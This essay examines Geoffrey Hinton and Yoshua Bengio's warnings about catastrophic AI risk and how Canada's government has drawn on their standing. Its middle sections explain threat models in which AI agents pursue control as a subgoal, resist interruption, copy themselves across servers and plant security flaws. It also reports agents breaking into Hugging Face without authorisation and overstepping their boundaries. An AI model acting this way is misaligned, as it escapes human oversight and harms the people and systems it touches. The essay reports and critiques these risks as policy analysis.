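# Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as advocates of AI safety, and what Canada made of their influence

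## The scientists, the public money behind them and the idea of soft power

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on artificial neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Hinton has worked mainly at the University of Toronto since 1987, and Bengio at the Université de Montréal since 1993. Since 2023 both have warned that AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, a danger that people in the field call catastrophic AI risk. They have taken the warning to foreign governments and the United Nations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the British government commissioned, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research laboratory in Montreal.

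Canadian research bodies funded work on neural networks when most computer scientists thought it a dead end, and the federal government later built a national AI strategy around the people whom that funding had gathered. As a result, a middle-sized country has two of the best-known voices on the dangers of AI, and it helped pay for their rise.

### How the two came to work in Canada

A neural network consists of many small computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called "weights". To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in each answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. Deep learning applies the same procedure to networks with many layers of units between input and output.

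In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton explained that people program the learning procedure, but what the network learns comes from the data, and "we don't exactly know how it's going to work". He said this while explaining why he worries about machines that outsmart their makers.

Hinton is British. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978, and by the mid-1980s he was on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University, according to his University of Toronto biography. He left the United States partly for political reasons. The magazine Toronto Life reports that he objected to the Reagan administration's interference in Central America, and that he and his wife, who were planning to adopt children from South America, did not want to raise them in a country engaged in that conflict.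 He also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, helped draw Hinton to Canada. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, a CIFAR publication, that he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". He told Global News that he also came because he liked Canadian society and because the country spent what little research money it had on basic work driven by curiosity.

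By then he already had a reputation. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had published an influential paper on backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each weight contributed to it. With the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski he had also devised the Boltzmann machine, a network based on an equation from nineteenth-century physics. In 2012 Hinton and two Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, with a network called AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. *Canada's foundational role in generative AI* (Sandusky, 2023) gives the margin as 41%, which is roughly the relative reduction in the error rate. Within a year almost every competitor had switched to the same method. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and he worked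 half-time for the company for the next ten years. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

Bengio's parents had emigrated from Morocco to Paris, and the family moved to Montreal when he was a child. The Université de Montréal hired him in 1993, after he had worked at Bell Labs in the United States. Much of his work concerns language. He brought "word embeddings" into neural networks, representing each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. In 2014 he and two younger colleagues, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, published a method called attention, which lets a network learn which words in a sentence to weigh most heavily at each step of translating it. Other researchers developed that idea into the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Also in 2014, Bengio helped invent generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces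 fake images and a second tries to detect them.

Global News' *ChatGPT wouldn't exist without Canadian AI pioneers* (2023) quotes Bengio answering "Yeah, definitely" when asked whether he could draw a direct line from his work to ChatGPT. Cohen's *The State of AI in Canada* (2026) notes that in October 2025 Bengio became the first living scientist to reach one million citations on Google Scholar.

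### The prizes

In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun its Turing Award for 2018, the highest honour in computer science. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reproduces the citation, which credits them with breakthroughs that "have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". LeCun is French and was then at New York University and Facebook, though he did postdoctoral research under Hinton and belonged to a CIFAR programme that Hinton ran. In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with the American physicist John Hopfield for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

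Canada has a third Turing laureate in AI, Richard Sutton of Edmonton, who shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto. The University of Alberta recruited him from the United States in 2003. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. AI companies now use it heavily to train chatbots.

All these committees honoured people for making the technology work, and none was judging whether it is dangerous. The laureates disagree about that. LeCun, who holds the same award for the same body of work, has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will take over. A prize therefore gets a scientist a hearing but does not show that his argument is right. Hinton saw this use for the Nobel at once, saying in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* that it "will make people take me more seriously".

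### What Canada paid for

CIFAR opened in 1982, and its first research programme was on AI and robotics. Hinton joined that programme in 1987. The institute is a registered charity funded by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Quebec and by foundations, companies and private donors, so its money is only partly public. NSERC, the federal council that funds science and engineering research, was clearly public. After the Nobel, in the University of Toronto's *In his words Geoffrey Hinton reflects on his Nobel Prize win*, Hinton singled out NSERC for paying for the kind of curiosity-driven research that led to the advances in neural networks.

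The support mattered most when neural networks were out of fashion. In the 1990s most of the field lost interest in them, and Hinton recalls that AI journals more or less refused papers on the subject. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton directed until 2013 and which continues as Learning in Machines & Brains. It put Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in regular contact. From 2005 it also ran a summer school, which had 28 students in its first year and more than 2,700 alumni by 2024.

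These details come from Sandusky's (2024) *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, written for CIFAR, which has every reason to emphasise its own role. Hinton's own accounts support the main point that modest, long-term Canadian funding helped to keep him going, but they do not show that Canada did so alone. He spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a research unit at University College London, and Google paid for half his time during the decade in which deep learning took over the industry.

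Federal politicians took notice after 2012. In 2016 Hinton and other researchers and AI leaders advised CIFAR and the government on a national plan, and in 2017 Ottawa launched the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy with CAD 125 million. CIFAR calls it the world's first national AI strategy, while Cohen calls it one of the first. A second phase, announced in 2022 and running to 2027, added CAD 443 million.

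The strategy is built around three institutes, each associated with one of the laureates. Mila in Montreal, where Bengio was scientific director, has more than 1,200 researchers and students. The Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton co-founded and has served as chief scientific adviser, has over 700 affiliated researchers. Amii in Edmonton, Sutton's institute, has over 400.

Ottawa designed the strategy to train and keep researchers, not to make advanced AI safe. Its funding was also small next to private investment elsewhere. Cohen counts about US$15 billion of private AI investment in Canada between 2013 and 2024, against about US$471 billion in the United States. Cohen also estimates that Canada had roughly 0.7% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2023, the lowest share in the G7. With so little capital and hardware, much of Canada's claim to be heard on AI has to rest on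 its people.

Hinton told Do that governments find it hard to support spending on basic research because politicians want results they can claim credit for, and such research often has no effect for many years. By the time his own research had an effect and Ottawa could celebrate his career, he had started to say alarming things about the technology.

### What soft power is

The advantage a country may draw from such people is usually called soft power. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who also served in the Pentagon and chaired the US National Intelligence Council, coined the term around 1990. To answer a popular book about American decline, he had added up the country's military and economic strength, and he thought the total left something out. In *Soft Power*, Nye (2004) describes the missing part as "getting others to want the outcomes that you want". Hard power consists of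 the other two ways to get those outcomes, coercion and payment.

Nye names three main sources of soft power: a country's culture, its political values when it lives up to them, and its foreign policy when others see it as legitimate. He separates these resources from results. Britain and France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, yet France fell, and a much-admired country may likewise fail to get what it wants. Polls can measure admiration, but whether it produced a policy outcome has to be judged case by case.

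Hinton's move to Canada in 1987 is a reasonable, if small, example of soft power. Canada had no hope of outspending the United States on AI, and it attracted him largely because he liked its society and the way it funded science. Money played some part too, since his fellowship came with a decent salary.

Nye's theory also covers smaller countries. Norway hosts peace talks around the world, and Nye quotes its foreign minister as saying that "we gain some access" by it. He also quotes Michael Ignatieff, the writer who later led Canada's Liberal Party, as saying that moral authority as a good international citizen is one of Canada's few assets in dealing with Washington. *The Information Revolution and American Soft Power* (Nye, 2002) adds two cases closer to AI, in which people outside government supplied knowledge or pressure that states then turned into a treaty. Campaign groups working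 with middle-sized powers, including Canada, brought about the treaty that bans land mines. A community of like-minded scientists settled what was known about the ozone layer, which helped make possible the international agreement reached in Montreal to protect it.

Nye's critics object that governments do not control most of this attraction, so it makes little sense to call it the country's power. Nye agrees that they have little control. He notes that much of American soft power came from Hollywood, Harvard, Microsoft and Michael Jordan, and that a liberal government neither can nor should run the culture. Universities, firms, churches and foundations build an appeal of their own, which "may reinforce or be at odds with official foreign policy goals". Nye concludes that governments should take all the more care that their own conduct does not undercut this appeal. He told an audience that,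 of his three sources of soft power, foreign policy is the one most open to government control (Nye 2004, in *America and Europe*).

That answer keeps the concept usable but doesn't settle the case of Hinton and Bengio. A professor's reputation can make his country attractive without making him an instrument of the state, and Nye observes elsewhere that private groups with soft power of their own can obstruct a government's aims. But in a 2025 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he argued that a free press and institutions able to take issue with the government add to American soft power, because people abroad admire a society that permits them. On that reasoning, a Canadian scientist who tells a foreign parliament that governments, Ottawa included, are doing too little might still raise Canada's standing.

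### What would count as using a scientist's standing

Nye offers no test for whether a government has made use of a particular person. But his distinction between resources and outcomes suggests asking whether the government has cited a scientist, sought his advice, followed it, funded his work or argued his case abroad.

A minister can easily borrow prestige by mentioning Canada's Nobel laureate in a speech, without committing the government to any policy. CIFAR did something similar in 2023, when Sandusky listed the foreign advisory posts of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun under the heading of Canada's role in AI safety. Seeking a scientist's advice means more, since it takes up officials' time and usually leaves a record. Ottawa received advice from Hinton on the 2017 strategy and from Bengio on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build generative AI.

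It is hardest to establish that a government followed a scientist's advice, because it may have acted for reasons of its own. The evidence is most persuasive when the advice was specific, came before the decision and went against what ministers would otherwise have preferred. By that standard the 2017 strategy is weak evidence, because a group of AI leaders helped design this AI research funding programme and Hinton later co-founded one of the institutes it supported.

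Grants for neural network research before 2023 helped to build Hinton's and Bengio's authority. Only funding for AI safety research would count as support for how they have used that authority since.

Canada would come closest to what Nye meant by soft power if its diplomats pressed other governments for measures that Hinton or Bengio had proposed, and got a better hearing because the scientists were Canadian. Other countries can also benefit from the scientists' influence. Britain appointed Bengio to chair its international report on AI safety, and at least part of any credit for that goes to Britain.

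A state can go only so far in using its scientists for soft power. Bengio and Hinton are worth listening to because they speak for themselves, and a government that tried to script them would lose that benefit. A government isn't at fault merely for declining their advice, since it also has to think about jobs, investment and relations with the United States. But if it praises their warnings and then does something else, it has abandoned the advice. Hinton and Bengio have given Ottawa many occasions to choose since 2023, and the question is whether Canada used their safety advocacy or departed from it.

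## What Hinton and Bengio warn of and what they ask governments to do

Until 2022, Hinton believed that computer models were weaker than the human brain, and Bengio believed that AI as capable as people was decades or centuries away. Both changed their minds within months and have explained why.

### How each man changed his mind

Hinton had long thought that neural networks trained on text were a powerful way for machines to handle language, but inferior to the way humans do. He told Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that his view changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data. He now suspected that what goes on inside them may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

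Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports the reason Hinton gave in a talk two days after the news of his resignation. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, all the others know it, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long and painful time to teach it to someone else. Hinton added that models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain and yet know about a thousand times as much as a person.

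Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, partly because of his age and partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He signed neither of the two open letters about AI that other researchers published that spring, saying he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. He told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people.

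Bengio gives the more searching account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. He followed the reasoning but had not "fully digested" what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed so distant, and the systems in his laboratory so incompetent, that he found it hard to feel threatened. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its successes impressed him more. He then saw that GPT-4 reasoned better, and suspected that OpenAI had mostly used more computing power and more or better data.

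Bengio had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, the ability they most lacked. If that gap was about to close, his old forecast made no sense. He replaced it with a range of 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read the research on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He writes that researchers tend to brush such thoughts aside because it hurts to think their work may do great harm, and he admits that biases may affect his own judgement too.

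Hinton and Bengio both went against their own interest when they began warning about AI, since their reputations rest on the technology. But both changed their minds because they saw how fast a few products improved. Neither had run an experiment in which a system escaped control, so their warnings have to be judged on their arguments.

### From capable machines to lost control

The argument is at its most explicit in an essay of May 2023. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, lays it out in numbered hypotheses and claims. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so that people could in principle build something equally intelligent. He also assumes that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what all its copies learn and read the whole internet. (Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, a figure he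 gives elsewhere, while computers can exchange trillions of model weights.)

Engineers already use reinforcement learning to train systems that pursue goals. If they combined this training with superhuman ability, they could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals by itself. Such a system would be dangerous unless its goals guaranteed human well-being, and Bengio argues that nobody knows how to guarantee that. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend the alignment problem.

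These are claims about what could happen, and Bengio himself raises the objection that the harm may not happen. He answers that nobody has yet built a sufficiently aligned system, and that a slight mismatch of goals matters more when the AI is far more powerful than the people who set its goals.

The key step in the argument concerns subgoals, which a system pursues only because they help with its task. For almost any long task it helps to keep running, to have more computing power and to avoid interruption, so an agent could come to protect itself and seek control although nobody programmed it to. Hinton told his 2023 audience that an AI able to create subgoals would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He was still making the point in September 2026, when *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that an AI "may derive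 subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even with no malicious person involved. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody defined harm clearly enough.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways a well-meaning company could end up with such a system. The reward signal engineers use in training usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may follow the instruction literally and miss its purpose. And training examples never cover every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. Bengio compares this to a corporation. Society wants useful goods from it but can only instruct it to make a profit within the law, so it finds loopholes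 or lobbies to change the law.

Hinton and Bengio blame competition for the failure to stop and fix these problems. Hinton said in 2023 that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to expect this while Google was competing with Microsoft and the United States with China. In Hampson's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says the race is now pushing "even the most ethical of the leaders" into risks they would not otherwise take. Bengio and colleagues note that competition can also remove human control even if no AI misbehaves. If checking an AI's decisions is slow and expensive, the companies, governments and armies that keep checking may lose out to rivals that don't.

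Finally, people might fail to regain control of AI once they had lost it. Even simple programs such as computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. A capable agent could copy itself across servers, acquire money, win people's trust and plant security flaws in code it helps to write. Bengio and colleagues think the worst outcome is large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

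These steps are not equally well supported. Few scientists dispute that brains are physical systems, and AI has improved since 2023 at least as fast as the two men feared. It is much less certain that real systems will form dangerous subgoals and hold to them, and that every safeguard will fail. There is some evidence on the subgoals. AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation in July 2026. In Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview of 6 October, Hinton describes systems that cross the boundaries set for them to find another route to their goal. Such incidents show agents overstepping limits to complete a task, but not an agent fighting for its own survival or an irreversible loss of control.

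Hinton thinks there is little time to find out. In the same interview, he estimated that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare rules and safety tests.

### Dangers that need no rogue machine

Both men also warn of harm that people could do with obedient AI. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to check whether a model could enable many people to make pandemic germs. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another 2023 essay, Bengio compares AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb takes scarce material and equipment, but anyone can download software, and laboratories already sell made-to-order DNA that a biologist would find hard to assess as a potential weapon. A few violent people with access would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hinton told Metz that he found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI.

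Of the dangers they warn of, cyberattacks have become real the fastest. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Bengio points to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first kept from the public because it could hack into software infrastructure, and says that security agencies in several countries are really concerned. He told AFP that the extreme case was the destruction of humanity, but that an attack that only shut down a banking system would still be "very, very serious".

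The third danger is concentration of power. Bengio and colleagues write that AI in the hands of a few actors could deepen global inequality and make mass manipulation and surveillance easier. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* quotes Bengio telling a Montreal conference that Canadian companies are "very likely" to lose out if the United States and China have the most powerful AI and Canada does not. This is a reason to build AI as well as to restrain it, and a minister could accept it without accepting any claim about extinction.

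### Mothers or machines without goals

Hinton and Bengio agree on the danger but not on the remedy. In 2023 Hinton said that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" but did not. He offered an idea at a Las Vegas conference on 12 August 2025, saying that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* reports. He reasons that people will not be able to dominate something much smarter than themselves, so it needs to care about them. According to Fortune (2025), the image comes from the only case Hinton can name of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one, which is a mother with her baby. He repeated the proposal in Toronto in the spring of 2026. It gives engineers a goal but no training method for reaching it, and making an AI reliably care about people is itself the alignment problem.

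Bengio would rather not build the motherly AI that Hinton proposes. In his May 2023 essay he wrote that people should avoid putting survival instincts into AI systems, which "should not be like us at all", and that systems which are not agents might be the safe alternative. At the Montreal conference he blamed all the catastrophic scenarios on the decision to "build machines that are agents". His laboratory, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would check the behaviour of AI agents.

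This is closer to an engineering programme, but anyone with a passive model can turn it into an agent, as hobbyists did in 2023 with a program called Auto-GPT. Bengio also concedes that even if people knew how to build safe AI, some might not do so. His technical remedy therefore needs rules as much as Hinton's does, which helps explain why the two men sign the same letters despite such different hopes.

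Hinton's position on stopping is less clear. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he has called for a ban on superintelligence but regards more powerful AI as inevitable. He gladly uses AI himself. He recently gave GPT a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm, and within minutes it designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results, which would once have taken a week. He can consistently support a ban that he doesn't expect, but officials who want to know whether to plan for one will not get a clear answer from him.

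### The open letters

The first letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also asked for dedicated regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, audits, liability and public money for safety research. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking to halt all AI research or products already on the market. Bengio signed the letter and Hinton did not. It has drawn 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories carried on training.

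The next statement, given in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), was a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sentence commits nobody to any particular measure, which must have made it easier for the heads of the three companies to sign.

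The third letter went much further. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio both signed, as did at least seven other Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two political opposites, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By August 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatories. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public consent.

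Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton signed another appeal in October 2026, joining 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

### Who pays for the campaigns

The Canadian journalist Brownell (2023) investigated who had organised and paid for the two letters of 2023. *Doom, Inc*, published by the business news site The Logic, describes "a coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade lawmakers and the public that AI could end humanity. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety shared a large donor, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that gets most of its money from Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk had also given money to the institute. Many of the people involved had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct careers and donations to wherever they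 do the most good. Brownell also found that Open Philanthropy had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian universities and institutions, and that a related fund had given two grants, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, to the founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada.

She also shows how the organisers used the scientists' names. The Future of Life Institute's president emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, to ask him to sign the extinction statement. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the pause letter, but he declined this time because he thought talk of extinction distracted people from present harms.

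Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replied that it had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. He said it had circulated the other organisation's statement because the two shared a goal. Bengio said he belonged to neither organisation, did not consider himself an effective altruist, and regarded signing the letters as essential to protecting democracy and humanity. He did not directly answer whether the movement's ideas had influenced him. Hinton and Open Philanthropy did not respond, and the Center for AI Safety did not answer on the record.

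Brownell reports no payment to Hinton or Bengio, and a donor's motives don't determine whether an argument about subgoals is true. But her findings affect how much weight the signatures deserve. When a funded group recruits signatories by citing people who have already signed, later signatures add less evidence than earlier ones. Funding may also influence who studies the question. Kyunghyun Cho, who invented the attention method with Bengio, told Brownell that the abundance of money had probably influenced younger academics.

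### Objections from inside Canada

Sutton, the third Canadian laureate, rejected the warnings. He told Brownell in 2023 that he had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He then read books by leading writers on the danger and found their disaster scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said, only people "using all the levers to generate fear". He was "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio, who he thought offered no worthwhile arguments either.

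Taken literally, this is too strong, because Bengio had published a numbered argument with objections and replies six months earlier, and a critic can say which claim fails. Sutton's better point is that each scenario strings together several events, and a story can be coherent and still be very unlikely. Bengio replies in the FAQ that even a small probability deserves attention when the harm is so large, and that governments already prepare for pandemics without knowing when one will come. Sutton was also speaking in 2023, when AI agents could do little and before any had broken into another company's systems.

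Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, has a narrower objection, to people who "throw out numbers, like 10 per cent" for the chance of extinction. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying in Montreal on 16 September 2026 that such a figure is "not a mathematical result" but a "gut vibe check" presented as a measurement.

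The two scientists largely agree with him on this. That same week, Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported Hinton's view that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were guessing at the odds. Bengio had written in 2023 that there are no statistics to draw on, because nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, and that no mathematical model can settle the debate.

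Bengio's FAQ does contain a formula, and it shows both the use of such numbers and their weakness. He asks experts to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society makes no relevant regulatory change:

- P(A): within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- P(B): given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
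- P(C): given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P(D): given A and either B or C, existing defences protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Suppose A, B and C are each given a 50% chance. The risk is about 2% if existing defences would work 95% of the time, and about 19% if they would work half the time. No one has measured how well those defences would work, so the result is also a guess, as Gomez says. But the exercise makes people state where they disagree.

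Bengio responds to the lack of numbers with a story about two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists shouldn't assert what they can't support, but that people who have to make decisions can't wait for proof. This is a good argument against governments doing nothing because they lack numbers. It doesn't establish how much growth they should give up, so Gomez's objection still holds on that point. To avoid this problem, Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that ministers need not agree on the odds beforehand. Gomez prefers rules grounded in "the technology as it exists today" and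 the near future. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Gomez's company sells AI models and Bengio's laboratory raises money to make AI safe.

Critics also say that fear of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. After Hinton left Google, some former colleagues were angry that he had kept quiet when the company's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs. The criticism applies less to Bengio, who helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. The two men's joint paper rejects a choice between addressing present and future harms, on the ground that they often share causes and remedies.

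### What they ask for

The requests have changed little since 2023. Most come from the joint paper that Hinton, Bengio and more than 20 other academics released in October 2023 and *Science* published in May 2024. Ottawa could act alone on some of them, such as research money and legal liability, but others need foreign partners because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

1. Proof of safety before release, with licences for the most powerful systems. In October 2023 Bengio and colleagues asked that developers carry the burden of proof, through a "safety case" that sets out hazards and evidence, and that governments prepare to license exceptionally capable AI. In October 2026 Hinton called for something like the approval that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs, according to Huxiu.
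2. Testing by outsiders. The joint paper would oblige developers to give external auditors access on site, including to a model's inner workings, from the start of its development.
3. Disclosure. The same paper asks regulators to require the registration of frontier models, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. Its signatories said that rules should not stop at having companies report the results of voluntary tests shortly before release.
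4. Money for safety research. In October 2023 they asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton and Bengio had earlier argued for as much as one dollar on safety for every dollar on capability, as Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, points out.
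5. Legal liability. The joint paper would make developers and owners of frontier AI answer for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
6. International institutions. In 2023 Bengio proposed putting the most powerful AI in the hands of international organisations that serve no single company or country. In September 2026 he told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, and a month later Hinton backed the call for a global containment body.
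7. Limits on superintelligence. In October 2023 both men asked governments to be ready to halt the development of AI with worrying capabilities. In October 2025 both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents.

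## Four views of what the warnings have meant for Canada

Canadians have argued less over the items on that list than over what the two men's campaign has done for the country. Ministers treat it as a source of national standing. Campaigners and academics reply that the government enjoys the standing but neglects the warning. Some technology executives think the warning has cost Canada business. A fourth view is that the influence belongs to Hinton and Bengio themselves, and to the foreign governments and international bodies that sought them out. Few people openly advocate this view, though a fair amount of evidence supports it.

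### Safety research as a national strength

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, made the government's case at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Brownell reports that he cited Bengio's new appointment as chair of Britain's international study of advanced AI as an example of how Canada was "front and centre when it comes to thought leadership". He also told her newspaper that "everyone acknowledged" a potential risk to humanity's existence, and that he was considering a Canadian counterpart to the new British and American safety bodies. The federal industry department, ISED, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

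Evan Solomon, a former journalist who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, has tied safety to the economy. That July he announced that the institute and CIFAR would join Britain's AI Security Institute in funding alignment research, so that the next AI systems would be "not only powerful but also reliable" (Government of Canada, 2025). When CIFAR committed a further CAD 1 million in February 2026, Solomon said such research would make the economy more resilient and confirm Canada as "a global leader in responsible AI" (CIFAR, 2026).

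ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the AI for All plan of June 2026, argues that people won't use a technology they think is dangerous, so protecting them speeds up adoption. "Trust is not a brake on innovation," the government writes. On this argument, a minister can fund safety research without giving up any growth, which appeals to a government that wants both.

Mark Carney launched Canada's national AI strategy at a Toronto hospital. In the transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), he credited Hinton, Bengio and Sutton with the foundational ideas behind today's AI systems and called their work a legacy that Canadian universities and institutes were continuing. He then said Canadians had to be honest about the risks, and listed deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation,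 threats to privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers. He praised Hinton and Bengio for their inventions, but his list left out loss of control, the danger that worries them most.

Ministers can point to stronger evidence from the autumn of 2026. On 16 September Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to CAD 300 million in Bengio's laboratory, LawZero. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that six days later, during the UN General Assembly, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate it. Bengio addressed a UN council at about the same time. On 2 October Carney appointed him to a new 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which is to advise on the national strategy and on making AI safer.

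Smaller gestures also support the view that Canada has listened to Hinton and Bengio. The Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), a fifty-minute video, introduces Bengio to federal civil servants as a world leader in AI, and a Senate committee heard testimony from Hinton in February 2026. A minister can reasonably say that a government does not ignore a man whose laboratory it funds and whose advice the prime minister has sought, but most of the people who make this case are ministers describing their own record.

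### The prestige without the advice

The critics' best quotation comes from Solomon's first speech as minister, in June 2025. He promised that the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and towards using Canadian AI and encouraging businesses to adopt it, The Logic reported. He didn't name anyone, but Hinton and Bengio were the country's two most famous sources of warnings.

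Few critics connect the government's choices to the scientists directly. The host of a podcast from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy comes close. In the introduction to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, he says Hinton's warnings grow more dire by the day, yet most governments, "including Canada’s, seem reluctant to get in the way". Taylor Owen, the centre's founding director, also sat on the task force that advised Solomon on the AI strategy. When the strategy came out, he told Osman (2026), in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*, that wherever it was specific it was "an AI adoption strategy". The government gave exact figures for its spending on computing power, but it promised laws to protect children and personal data without saying what they would contain or how it would enforce them.

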